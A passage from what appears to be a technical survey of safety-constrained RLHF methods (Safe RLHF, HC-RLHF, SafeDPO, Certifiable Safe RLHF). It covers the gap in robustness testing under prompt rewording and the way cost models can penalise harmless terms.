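The middle term discourages the trained model π from drifting too far from the original model π_ref. The prompt corresponds to the observation and the answer to the action. A full answer to a dangerous question could score high on both helpfulness and harm, so the same conflict between reward and safety can arise.

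A limited search found no study that altered such a model's prompts and reported both helpfulness and harm before and after. *Safe RLHF* plots reward against cost for a set of evaluation prompts, and its training includes prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. This shows how the model handles different prompts, not how its answer changes when someone rewords one.

Among later methods, HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average harm with a high-confidence guarantee based on Seldonian methods, while SafeDPO turns the problem into supervised learning. The search found no paired results for these methods either. As with other Seldonian methods, the HC-RLHF guarantee presumably does not cover prompts unlike those used to establish it.

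Such a test would also be harder to design than one for a robot. An ε-ball is a sensible way to limit changes to a speed reading, but changing one word of a prompt can leave its meaning intact or reverse it. If the meaning changes, a different answer may be correct. The evaluator would therefore need rewordings that people agree are equivalent.

The harm score may itself depend on wording. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the original cost model for penalising certain terms regardless of context, and for having to rate one of two harmless answers as more harmful. An answer about how to "kill" a frozen computer program might score as more harmful than one about how to "close" it. An evaluator who relies on that score could mistake a change in wording for a loss of safety, so people would have to check at least a sample of the answers.
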